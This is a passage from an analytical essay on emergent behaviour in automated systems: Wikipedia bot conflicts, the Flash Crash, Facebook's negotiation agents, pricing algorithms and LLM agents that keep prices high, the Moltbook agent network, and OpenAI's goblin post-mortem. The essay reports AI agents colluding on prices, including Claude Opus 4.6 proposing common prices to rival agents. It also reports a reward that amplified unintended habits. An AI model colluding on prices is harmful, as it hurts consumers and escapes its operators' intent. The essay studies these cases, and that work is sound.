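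To find out how common such cases were, Geiger and Halfaker sorted the reverts using more than 60 patterns in the notes that bots leave with their edits, and checked random samples by hand. Repairs to redirects and to links between languages made up 95.8% of the article reverts. Their most cautious estimate was that at most 4% were real conflicts. Excluding slow and one-sided reverts left 3,007 possible cases, or about 0.5%.

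The real conflicts came from human instructions and mistakes. Mathbot wrote links in a long form that FrescoBot was programmed to shorten, and the two reverted each other 41 times between 2010 and 2012 before anyone noticed. In 2016 a bug made CyberBot II delete parts of references, which AnomieBOT then restored. They made 396 reverts across 15 pages. CyberBot II's automatic notes described its edits as "rescuing" sources, so an investigator who relied on them would have blamed AnomieBOT.

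The English Wikipedia did have guardrails, since a committee must approve each bot's task in advance and any administrator can block a bot that malfunctions. These controls apply to one bot at a time, so the committee could not tell that two acceptable tasks would clash. A limit on repeated reverts by the same pair on the same page would have stopped Mathbot and FrescoBot early. But it would also have interrupted legitimate work, since some bots add a notice whenever a page is locked and others remove it when the lock expires.

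Geiger and Halfaker knew English Wikipedia best and may have missed conflicts elsewhere. Both had also worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site. But their reclassification fits Tsvetkova and colleagues' own observation that bots maintaining links between languages accounted for most of the reverts. *Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration* (2024) still describes pairs that reverted each other for years, and attributes reverts between bots mainly to differing guidelines and instructions.

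### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices fell by 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. *The Flash Crash: The Impact of High Frequency Trading on an Electronic Market* cites a survey from that June in which more than 80% of US retail advisors named overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading as the main cause of the crash.

Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the crash. They published their staffs' joint findings on 30 September 2010 (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*). According to the summary in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), the European debt crisis had already unsettled the market when a mutual fund company started a program at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1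 billion. E-minis are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the trading volume in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

Volume was a poor guide to how many real buyers there were. The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade constantly but hold few contracts. They soon began trading the contracts among themselves. In about 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. These trades counted as volume, so the selling program sold faster.

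A simple model shows how such a rule can feed on itself. Suppose that unrelated trading comes to B contracts a minute, and that each contract the program sells leads to m contracts of trading in that minute. If s is the number the program sells this minute, then

next minute's sales = 0.09 × (B + m × s).

If m is below 1/0.09, or about 11, sales level off. Above that, they keep growing until something else stops them. Nobody has shown that trading on 6 May passed this threshold, but in the model, sales can keep growing without any error in the program or unusual behaviour by the other traders.

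Within the previous year, the same company had sold 75,000 contracts using a mixture of manual trading and algorithms that took account of price and time as well as volume. That sale took more than five hours, whereas the one on 6 May took about 20 minutes. The difference suggests that the program's settings mattered, although the state of the market had changed too. The program's selling can't have been enough by itself to make prices fall, because it had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and kept selling until about 2:51 while prices were rising.

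At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system halted trading in the E-mini for five seconds. According to CME Group, which runs the exchange, the price had just fallen 12.75 points in about half a second. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* that the exchange designed the halt to prevent a cascade of stop orders, which are instructions to trade automatically once the price reaches a set level. During the halt traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but none of the orders went through. The price steadied when trading resumed, then rose by more than 40 points. The timing is good evidence that the pause stopped the fall, although nobody can test what would have happened without it.

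Pauses elsewhere made matters worse because many firms that normally stood ready to buy individual shares had programmed their systems to stop trading after sharp price moves. This was a sensible precaution for each firm, but many stopped at about the same time, leaving few buyers. Some orders then traded at placeholder prices as low as one cent or as high as $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. In response, regulators introduced a shared guardrail that halted trading in a covered share for five minutes across all US markets if its price moved 10% within five minutes.

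The cause remains disputed. Kirilenko and colleagues compared trading records for 6 May with those for the three days before and found that high-frequency traders had not changed their trading pattern when prices fell. Together with the slower market makers, they never held more than 6,000 contracts net, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. These findings make a sudden change in the high-frequency programs an unlikely explanation, but the programs may still have contributed, because a trading pattern that is harmless in a calm market can do damage in a thin one.

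Menkveld and Yueshen, in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, emphasise a breakdown in arbitrage, the trading that normally keeps prices in different markets in line. On their account, the seller had to rely on buyers in a single market. The data company Nanex denied that the large seller had submitted any orders for immediate execution, but Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its sell orders were for immediate execution. In 2015, US authorities alleged that Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, had contributed to the crash by placing large orders that he intended to cancel. Sarao pleaded guilty to this practice the following year, but the plea does not settle how much his orders affected the price that day. In the statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that "there was no one culprit". That seems the safest reading of the evidence,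 even though regulators had a record of every trade.

### Negotiation bots and the "secret language"

In the cases so far, someone had written the rules that the programs followed. Lewis and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, instead trained agents at Facebook to negotiate. Two agents had to divide a few books, hats and balls, and each had its own private values for the items. The agents first learned to imitate human negotiations, and reinforcement learning then rewarded them for the value of the items they obtained.

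When two agents learned from conversations with each other, their English deteriorated into repetition, with phrases such as "to me to me to me". In July 2017 news reports announced that the bots had invented a secret language and that Facebook had shut them down in alarm. (Claims of a secret language returned in 2026 with Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.)

The agents drifted from ordinary English because their reward depended on the final deal and gave them no reason to keep using English. They had learned it by imitation, but once both were changing together, neither had a partner that required it. Facebook's researchers had already seen this problem and dealt with it by updating only one agent, keeping its partner fixed as a model trained on human dialogue, and mixing in more training on human examples. Their paper lists more varied language "without diverging from human language"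 as a goal for later work, so they regarded the drift as a technical nuisance. They wanted agents that could talk to people, and changing the set-up was an ordinary part of the experiment.

The missing guardrail was a term in the reward for staying close to human language. Developers of later models commonly add one:

adjusted reward = task reward − β × distance from the original model.

A larger β holds the model closer to the way it wrote before reinforcement learning.

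The drift was a design failure, but it also depended on interaction, since a fixed partner largely prevented it. The published samples can't show whether the repeated words meant anything. One test would be to shuffle one agent's words before the other received them. If the deals stayed the same, the repetition probably carried no message.

The paper describes a better candidate for surprising behaviour, in which some agents showed interest in an item that was worthless to them and later gave it up as if making a concession. Nobody had programmed this tactic. But the human negotiations used in training contained a variety of tactics, so reinforcement learning may have amplified something the agents had already picked up.

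### Pricing algorithms that learned not to compete

In the strongest counter-case, the programs had no rule about each other's prices and no human examples to imitate. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues put two simple learning algorithms in a simulated market (*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, 2020). Each algorithm chose from 15 prices, with both sellers' previous prices as input. The algorithms could not communicate, and nobody programmed them to cooperate.

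They used a method called Q-learning. Each algorithm keeps a table of values Q(s, a), which estimate the long-run profit from charging price a after the pair of previous prices s. After each round it updates the relevant entry:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (profit + δ × best Q in the next situation).

Here α sets how fast the algorithm learns, and δ sets how much weight it gives future profit. The algorithm usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but at first it often tries other prices at random.

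The researchers measured the outcome on a scale from 0, the profit under ordinary competition, to 1, the profit if the two sellers acted as a monopoly:

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

The algorithms typically ended up between 0.7 and 0.9. High prices could have meant simply that they had failed to learn to compete, so the researchers forced one of them to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and both prices returned to their earlier levels over the next several rounds. This temporary punishment made undercutting unprofitable. When the researchers made the algorithms give little weight to future profit, most of the extra profit disappeared, as expected if the threat of punishment was keeping prices high.

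This behaviour was emergent in the sense used here, because no one had specified the high prices or the punishment. It is also much harder to infer from the design than the book-price loop. But the designers chose a reward for long-run profit and a memory of the rival's last price, and the strategy depended on both.

One objection is that the learning was extremely slow. It took hundreds of thousands of rounds, and at one price change a day, 365,000 rounds would last a thousand years. A company could train its algorithm in a simulation first, but the algorithm might then meet a rival that behaved differently. Other researchers question whether the algorithms learned to collude. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, studied simple algorithms trading a storable good and argued that high profits could result from algorithms that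 stop experimenting before they discover that a lower price would be more profitable. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design and Pricing*, found that the outcome depended heavily on the updating method. Prices came much closer to competitive levels when each algorithm also learned what it would have earned from the prices it had not chosen. Calvano and colleagues' forced price cut is good evidence against Abada and Lambin's explanation in Calvano's set-up, but it doesn't show that other learning methods would behave the same way.

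Some evidence from real markets comes from *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), a study of German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both adopted the software. The researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in pricing patterns and could not inspect the programs, so they could not rule out that the stations' owners had chosen settings that discouraged price cuts.

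Language models reach high prices much faster. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 agents a similar market and told them to maximise long-run profit. Within a few hundred rounds the agents settled on prices above the competitive level, without any instruction to collude. The wording of the prompt had a large effect. A prompt mentioning that undercutting a competitor usually sells more led to lower prices than one warning against harming profitability, though both led to prices above the competitive level. The agents' written reasoning often referred to avoiding a price war, and further tests suggested that this concern contributed to the high prices. GPT-4's training data presumably included a good deal about price wars, so these agents started with relevant knowledge, unlike the Q-learning algorithms.

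In February 2026, Andon Labs, which tests agents in simulated businesses, reported a more explicit case, in which Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents in a vending-machine contest. The agents were instructed to do whatever it took to maximise their bank balance, and they could email one another. The behaviour was partly designed in through the instruction, while the email channel made an open agreement possible. Only counterfactual tests could separate these two influences.

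## Observing Moltbook to separate agents' own behaviour from human prompting

The researchers who ran the pricing experiments wrote the agents' instructions and could change them. Outsiders studying Moltbook usually couldn't even read the agents' instructions. Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. As on Reddit, users post in communities, called submolts, and comment and vote on posts, but only agents can take part while humans watch. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) counted 184,909 agents that had posted or commented by 6 October. Weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 during the launch and later fell by more than 90%, although the site was still gaining about 10,000 posts a day.

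The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that the developer Peter Steinberger launched in November 2025. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) explains that OpenClaw works with any language model and keeps the rest of the agent in text files that the owner or the agent can edit. SOUL.md describes the agent's personality, MEMORY.md holds notes on its past, and HEARTBEAT.md wakes it on a schedule. To join Moltbook, an owner installs skill.md, a file the site supplies. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) reports that this file instructs the agent to return at regular intervals, download a checklist from Moltbook's server and work through it. On a typical visit the agent reads the feed and may also comment or post.

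Within days of the launch, agents on Moltbook proclaimed a religion called Crustafarianism, based on crustaceans and moulting. In other posts, agents asked whether they were conscious, discussed a secret language or declared humanity obsolete. Elon Musk described the site as "the very early stages of the singularity". In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to find out how much of this came from the agents and how much from people prompting them.

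### Who was behind the accounts

Very little stopped a person from posting as an agent. Moltbook asked owners to confirm each agent by email and with a post on X, but it couldn't check who or what wrote the agent's posts. At first it also lacked effective limits on how many agents one person could register or how fast they could post. Li cites an investigation by the security firm Wiz, which found that the site had left open a database containing the agents' access keys, and anyone with a key could post as that agent. Wiz also found that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each.

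A later count by Zerhoudi and colleagues looks quite different. They found 106,916 X accounts linked to agents, all but eight of them to only one agent each, and concluded that there were no bot farms. Part of the difference is that most registered agents never posted. But the number of X accounts is poor evidence about the number of people, because one person could have opened many of them. Of these accounts, 71.1% had neither a profile picture nor a description, and the median account had no followers.

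Some of the alarming material was never on Moltbook. Li reports that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risks from AI, found that several viral screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist.

### How the timing method works

Li's method relies on the schedule for agents' visits. Moltbook's instructions originally told agents to wait at least four hours between visits, so an agent left to itself should post at fairly even intervals. An owner who prompts an agent by hand might ask for three posts in an hour and then none overnight.

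Li collected 226,938 posts by 55,932 agents over the first fourteen days. Comments were left out of the calculation because agents can reply at any time. For each account with at least five posts, Li put the posts in order, measured the gaps between them, and discarded gaps of under a second as duplicates. The last step was to calculate the coefficient of variation:

CV = standard deviation of the gaps / mean gap.

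Two invented agents show how it works:

| | Gaps between posts (hours) | Mean | Standard deviation | CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 4, 4, 5, 4, 3 | 4 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| Agent B | 0.2, 11, 1, 0.5, 7.3 | 4 | 4.37 | 1.09 |

For agent A, the squared differences from the mean are 0, 0, 1, 0 and 1. Their average is 0.4, and the square root of that is 0.63. Both agents post once every four hours on average, but B's gaps vary about seven times as much as A's.

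Li treated a CV below 0.5 as a sign of autonomous operation and a CV above 1.0 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 accounts with enough posts to classify, 15.3% were below 0.5, 54.8% were above 1.0, and the rest were in between. The remaining 82% of all accounts had posted too little.

Timing evidence is more convincing when it shows coordination. Li found that four accounts wrote 32.4% of the comments collected in the first ten days, nearly all of them on 5 February. When two or more of these accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, which would be very unlikely if the agents were acting independently. However, the comments were more varied than average, which fits less well with Li's view that a single person ran all four accounts.

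### Where six viral themes came from

Li then searched for the earliest post on each of six themes and looked up its author's CV. Li also compared how common each theme was before and after a security breach that took the site offline. Moltbook reset every agent's access key before restarting on 3 February, so owners had to reconnect their agents.

| Theme | First author's timing | Share of content before and after | Li's verdict |
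|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 10.2% to 4.0% | Human |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 0.51% to 0.18% | Human |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | Fell 2.5-fold | Human |
| Hostility to humans | In between (0.88) | 0.43% to 0.06% | Human |
| "My human" | Unknown | 17.2% to 4.4% | Platform |
| Secret language | Unknown | 0.75% to 0.48% | Mixed |

No theme began with a clearly regular account, and Li counts this as support for the method. But only four of the accounts that started themes had a CV. Since 84.7% of classifiable accounts were not regular, picking four at random would produce no regular ones 51% of the time (0.847⁴) and at least three irregular ones 39% of the time.

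The keyword search is also a weak way to find an origin. The search for consciousness included words such as "awareness" and "existence", and its earliest match was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li thought the post was too sophisticated for an untrained system, but language models write fluently on such subjects. Other agents could also have reached the same theme without seeing that post. Crustafarianism is easier to trace because somebody had to invent the name. But the first post to use the name only identifies the account, and the account's owner may have suggested the idea.

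The best-supported case is the phrase "my human". Moltbook's skill.md suggested that agents "share something you helped your human with today", so affectionate posts about owners were at least partly a result of the platform's design. The same file also suggested starting a discussion about "AI/agent life", which could easily have prompted posts about consciousness, but Li attributes that theme to human prompting. OpenClaw's default files may have contributed too. Lewis found that by April the default SOUL.md began "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." An owner who never edited this file could have prompted posts about identity without meaning to.

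Li interprets the drop in these themes after the restart as a sign that they needed human effort to continue. But "my human" dropped more than three of the four themes that Li attributes to people, so a large drop doesn't show whether a theme came from an owner's prompt or the platform's suggestion. The mix of posts also changed after the restart, with more promotion and much less casual conversation, and the novelty may have worn off.

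### Why an unprompted agent can look irregular

An agent does not have to post every time it visits. Suppose it visits at fixed intervals and posts with probability p on each visit. The number of visits from one post to the next then has a mean of 1/p and a standard deviation of √(1 − p)/p, so

CV = √(1 − p).

The agent has to post on more than three-quarters of its visits to score below 0.5. An agent that posts only when it finds something relevant would often score too high to count as autonomous, even if its owner never intervened.

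Interruptions and changes of schedule push the figure higher. The table gives results for some invented agents that nobody prompts after setting them up.

| Posting pattern | CV |
|---|---|
| Every four hours | 0 |
| Every four hours, but the owner's laptop is off for part of the night, leaving a 12-hour gap each day | 0.58 |
| At random on half of its visits | 0.71 |
| At random on one visit in ten | 0.95 |
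| Every four hours, with one 44-hour gap among 60 normal ones | 1.09 |
| Every four hours for four days, then every half-hour for five days | 1.23 |

The last two patterns are realistic. Li reports that the shutdown lasted 44 hours, and the method description does not mention removing that gap. If the gap stayed in the data, many perfectly regular agents would have scored above 1.0. Zerhoudi and colleagues also found, from archived copies of Moltbook's instructions, that the site changed the interval between visits from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February, which was within Li's fourteen days. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026), a study of whether agents take after their owners, uses similar timing measures but predicts that automated posts will cluster around 30-minute gaps, OpenClaw's default.

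Real agents show the same problem. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active agents still running near the end of their data, and 99 of them had irregular timing. These accounts acted in rapid bursts separated by long silences. The busiest agent had a median gap of 0.012 seconds between actions, which no human could manage. The result shows that irregular timing can come from software, but it doesn't directly overturn Li's classification, because Zerhoudi and colleagues used a threshold of 0.7 and counted comments as well as posts.

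One early poster on consciousness may have been such a case. On 28 January an account called Dominus asked whether its "learning loop" amounted to experience. Lewis accepts that the timing of this post proves nothing, but found that Dominus published a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one that night. Lewis takes such speed to rule out human puppeteering, but it only rules out a person typing each comment. The owner could still have written a personality file about consciousness or asked for posts on the subject.

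Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, found that activity on Moltbook peaked during North American and European business hours. They took this as indirect evidence that people ran most agents interactively. But OpenClaw runs on the owner's machine, so scheduled agents would show a similar daily pattern if many owners switched their computers off at night.

It is just as easy to mistake an owner's instructions for an agent's own behaviour. An owner could write "You believe humans are obsolete. Post about it at every visit" and never touch the agent again. Its posts would appear at regular times, so Li's method would classify it as autonomous. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes Moltbook agents as closer to programmable personas than to independent actors, because owners' files set their beliefs, tone and posting rules. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) found that post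 length varied 36% less within a Moltbook account than within a Reddit account, which fixed prompts might explain.

The regular accounts in Li's data also posted a median of 11.3 times a day, whereas an agent that posts once per visit on a four-hour schedule would post only six times. Some of these accounts may have switched to the half-hourly schedule, and others may have run on their own scripts.

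Li looked for other signs of human involvement that should have been more common among irregular accounts, such as promotional language and suspicious owner accounts on X. The association was close to zero in both cases. Cramér's V, which measures how strongly two classifications go together on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.04 for both content and ownership, which chance could explain. Li suggests that timing, content and ownership capture different kinds of human influence. That may be true, but then neither of the other measures confirms what irregular timing means. *Manufactured Authenticity* (2026), which adapts the timing measure to online markets, is more cautious and treats regular timing only as evidence of "automation-consistent behavior".

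### Who came back first after the shutdown

Because content and ownership provide no support, Li relies mainly on what happened when the site restarted, but the paper contradicts itself about who came back first. In one place, Li writes that human-operated agents did, citing the fact that 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. In another, Li writes that scheduled agents resumed before human operators did because they needed no manual reconfiguration. The evidence is that 47.9% of classifiable accounts were regular between 3 and 6 February, up from 9.2% just before.

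The explanations conflict, but the figures are compatible, because irregular accounts could have dominated the first six hours while regular ones joined over the following days. This fits the claim that human-operated agents returned first. The 47.9% doesn't support the opposite claim, because a share measured over several days doesn't show which agents returned first. The reset also applied to every agent, so a scheduled agent needed its owner's help as much as any other.

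But the evidence that humans returned first is weaker than it looks. In the full fourteen days of data, 54.8% of accounts were irregular. The 36.9% figure may come from an earlier version of the analysis, since Li mentions that the irregular share rose when the data were extended. Using 54.8% instead reduces the difference from about 51 percentage points to 33.

The shutdown gap could explain some of what remains. An account that returned within six hours had probably posted before the shutdown, so its record would contain one very long gap, while accounts that joined later had no such gap. Measurements that begin after the restart leave the gap out, which could also have helped raise the regular share to 47.9%.

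Even the length of the shutdown is uncertain. According to Li's methods section, the site went offline at 17:35 on 31 January and returned at 13:25 on 3 February, which is 68 hours. The introduction gives 1 February as the start, which would fit 44 hours. With either start date, there should have been no activity on 2 February. Yet Li counts 101 comments that day from the four coordinated accounts, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found a spike in activity around 1–2 February. Either some of the dates are wrong or the site was not completely offline.

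A better test would classify accounts using only their posts from before the shutdown, then compare how quickly the regular and irregular ones returned. Li did the study in under three weeks, relying heavily on AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

### Emergent order and shallow conversation

Other researchers focused more on what the agent population did as a whole than on who was prompting the agents. Zhang and colleagues report that agents spontaneously developed governance, economies, tribal identities and organised religion within three to five days. They detected these institutions by searching for keywords, so a post that discusses voting or trade counts towards governance or the economy even if no agent governed or traded. The religion, Crustafarianism, accounted for 153 of the 137,485 posts in their data.

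Hostility to humans was also rare. Zhang and colleagues classified 646 posts (0.47%) as hostile and 13,644 (9.92%) as friendly. Readers may have had a different impression because the highest-scoring post, titled "NUCLEAR WAR", had 730,718 upvotes, about 27 times the number of agents in the study. The next three highest-scoring posts came from SlimeZone, EnronEnjoyer and MilkMan, three of the four accounts that Li identified as coordinated. Another post had publicised a flaw in the voting system. The scores were probably inflated, and in any case they are not a reliable guide to what most agents produced.

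Several studies measured reciprocity. A link between two agents is reciprocal if each has commented on a post by the other.

| Study | Agents | Period | Reciprocal links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 55,932 | 14 days | 1.09% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 27,269 | 9 days | 4.1% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 120,811 authors of posts | 40 days | 3.3% |
| De Marzo and colleagues | 184,909 | About 8 months | Not measured |

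Zerhoudi and colleagues cite reciprocity rates of 22% for Twitter and 30–60% for other online communities. Li's figure is probably too low, because the data contained complete threads for only 11.6% of comments, and a link looks one-sided when either half of an exchange is missing. Even so, all three Moltbook rates are far below the human rates.

The conversations were also shallow. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that in 85.6% of threads with comments, no comment ever received a reply, and 91.4% of authors never commented under their own posts. De Marzo and colleagues found that only 13.2% of discussions were completely flat, but they considered only those with at least 25 comments. There, the longest chain of replies typically had three levels, and larger discussions were hardly any deeper.

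Low reciprocity doesn't show that the agents were incapable of conversation, because until about 1 March Moltbook's checklist didn't tell them to look for replies to their own posts. Agents that followed it closely would rarely return to a thread. After the site made replying the first priority, the share of threads in which the original poster took part fell only from 13.1% to 12.7%, but Zerhoudi and colleagues had just four days of data after the change.

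De Marzo and colleagues make the best-documented case for collective order. A few posts got enormous numbers of comments while most got hardly any, and the flow of new comments fell roughly in proportion to a post's age, as on human platforms. But upvotes grew as the number of comments raised to the power 0.79, so a post with twice the comments had about 1.7 times the upvotes, compared with roughly twice on Reddit. This pattern persisted for months and held up in checks on downvotes, posters' popularity and the age of posts.

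Nobody specified these regularities, and they arise from many agents sharing a site, so they count as emergent in the sense used here. But the feed can rank posts by score, which may concentrate attention on high-scoring posts even if the agents largely ignore content. De Marzo and colleagues concede that they cannot fully verify the agents' autonomy, but argue that the volume of activity makes human control of each interaction implausible. That volume is a good reason to think that software produced most of the text, but it helps little in identifying who started a particular viral theme.

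*MoltNet* (2026) reports stronger signs of social influence among 148,000 agents over a month. Agents posted more after receiving many upvotes, moved away from their stated personas and adopted the habits of particular communities. These changes look like amplified behaviour, although an owner who saw a post succeed might have asked the agent for similar ones. The study describes agents objecting when others broke a community's norms, whereas Zerhoudi and colleagues found no evidence of such enforcement.

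Yee and Koh (2026), in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, looked for useful cooperation among 90,704 agents. They found 164 technical discussions that met their criteria for collaboration, and only 6.7% of these reached the quality score they set for success. The group discussions scored much worse than single-agent threads. They acknowledge that the groups may have had harder problems, so the comparison is weak evidence that collaboration made the results worse.

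### Changing the instructions for everyone

Zerhoudi and colleagues came closest to a counterfactual test. Because all the agents downloaded the same instructions from Moltbook, a change to a file altered one influence on the whole population. The researchers found six changes in archived copies and compared activity before and after each. A limit on comments in January had no visible effect. The results for the other five were:

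| Change | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits every 30 minutes instead of every four hours (5 February) | Posts that received a comment | 90.1% | 32.0% |
| Limits on agents in their first 24 hours (8 February) | Average actions on first day | 32.9 | 4.0 |
| Ban on cryptocurrency promotion in the main forum (14 February) | Such posts per day | 24,055 | 4,167 |
| Puzzle before posts appeared, and looser rules on following (25 February) | Posts flagged as spam | 8.3% | 15.6% |
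| New checklist, including advice not to post just because time had passed (about 1 March) | Posts per day | 33,868 | 17,616 |

The new-agent limits provide some of the clearest evidence. Average posts on an agent's first day barely changed, from 3.78 to 3.57, while total actions fell sharply. A general loss of interest would probably have reduced both. However, the rule allowed only three posts, so an average of 3.57 suggests that Moltbook did not enforce it strictly or that the researchers defined "first day" differently from the site. A few accounts that flooded the site with comments could also have inflated the earlier average for total actions.

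Cryptocurrency posts on the main forum fell by 83% after the ban, but most of that decline was part of a general drop in posting, which followed an unusual surge on 11 and 12 February. Cryptocurrency posts made up 40.5% of the forum's posts before the ban and 35.7% afterwards. Together with the daily counts, these shares imply that other posts there fell by about 79% over the same period.

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that firm limits and explicit steps change behaviour while general advice does not. Their clearest example is upvoting, which Moltbook had long recommended in skill.md but made a checklist step only in March. The share of comments with upvotes then rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%. They attribute traits that survived all six changes, such as the agents' similar self-descriptions, to the underlying models. OpenClaw's default personality files could also explain why these traits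 persisted, since Moltbook's changes did not touch those files.

### What the public record leaves out

Some studies assume that no humans were involved. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) states that there are "no human users in the interaction loop", although the exposed keys had allowed people to post as agents. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) is more careful and does not claim to have verified that every account was non-human, even though its busiest account published 6,384 posts in 15 days, which suggests automation.

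Better detection of automation would still not distinguish between most of the possible causes of a post. Suppose an agent posts that it is afraid of deletion. Its owner may have written that fear into SOUL.md, or the default file may have encouraged the agent to reflect on its identity. Moltbook's invitation to discuss agent life could have prompted the post. The model might also have drawn on science fiction in its training data, or imitated ten similar posts it had just read. Any of these could produce the same words at the same time of day.

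The owner's files would show any explicit instruction, but they are usually on a private machine. Even with the files, an investigator would need to rerun the agent with a blank personality, a different model or an empty feed to see whether the original personality, model or feed affected its behaviour. Yee and Koh note that their data do not record which model ran each agent. Imitation is easier to study when there is a record of what each agent could see before it wrote. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) analyses a separate case that has such a record.

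## Case reports that trace a behaviour to training, prompts or settings

A company that trains and runs a model can inspect records that Moltbook's observers never had, including the rewards, training data and system prompts. When its model behaves oddly, the company sometimes publishes a post-mortem explaining what went wrong and why, and one of the most detailed is about goblins.

### OpenAI's goblins

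Starting with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company found the cause. Staff were checking GPT-5.1's verbal tics after users complained that it was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had come across a few goblins asked them to check that word too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but nobody was especially alarmed.

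The creatures became more frequent still with GPT-5.4, and this time staff noticed that they clustered among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Its system prompt described a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Mentions per response were therefore

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

times as common under Nerdy as elsewhere.

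OpenAI took this as evidence that a general internet trend wasn't the cause. A fashionable word picked up from training text should have appeared fairly evenly across personalities, because they all run on the same model. But the clustering doesn't show why the word was more common with Nerdy. People who choose that personality may ask more questions about fantasy games, and a prompt that calls for playful language could lead the model to mention goblins without any special training.

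Staff then examined the training itself. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Because both answers came from the same task, the users' choice of topic can't explain the difference. However, an answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to favour playfulness. A cleaner test would be to replace "goblin" with an ordinary word in one answer and score it again. The post-mortem does not report such a test or the size of the difference in scores.

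This did not explain the goblins that appeared without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the prompt, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. To use invented figures, mentions might have risen from 1% to 4% of answers with the prompt and from 0.01% to 0.04% without it. A habit can therefore spread to every personality and still be far more common in one.

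Later training could then reinforce it. Developers often reuse a model's own answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate a set of sample responses. If rewarded answers contain more goblins, so do the examples, and the next model learns from those. A simple calculation shows how fast such a loop can run. If an answer with the word is w times as likely to be selected as one without it, then

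odds of the word after n rounds = starting odds × wⁿ.

With w = 2, a word that starts out in one answer per thousand appears in about 3% of answers after five rounds and about half after ten. If the developer then removes the preference, w becomes 1 and the word stays as common as it was. The real process is much messier, and OpenAI gives no figure for the strength of the loop, but this is one way a habit can outlast the reward that produced it.

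OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and use of the creature words dropped in GPT-5.4 Thinking. Yet GPT-5.5, which never offered the personality, used them more than GPT-5.4 did. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and retiring the personality removed a prompt but not what the models had already learned. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing goblins and gremlins. After investigating further, it added raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons to the list of tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

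As a stopgap, OpenAI added a line to Codex's instructions that begins, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons". Tech Edition's *ChatGPT develops a goblin obsession after OpenAI tweaks personality settings* reports that OpenAI published its explanation in response to outsiders who noticed the line and wondered why it was there. The company also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. The post-mortem doesn't report how often a model trained after both changes uses creature words, which would be the most direct test of the explanation.

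On the available evidence, this was amplified behaviour that began with a design failure. It involved no new capability, since earlier models could already write about goblins. OpenAI's account explains the habit's growth better than its origin, and the company accepts that the first goblins may have appeared before GPT-5.1.

### Testing whether such a habit can spread

Researchers outside OpenAI have since tried to produce the same kind of spread deliberately. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained 120 versions of two small models, each on one of four behaviours under one of 15 system prompts. One of the behaviours was mentioning goblins. They then tested every version under the other prompts and calculated

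narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts.

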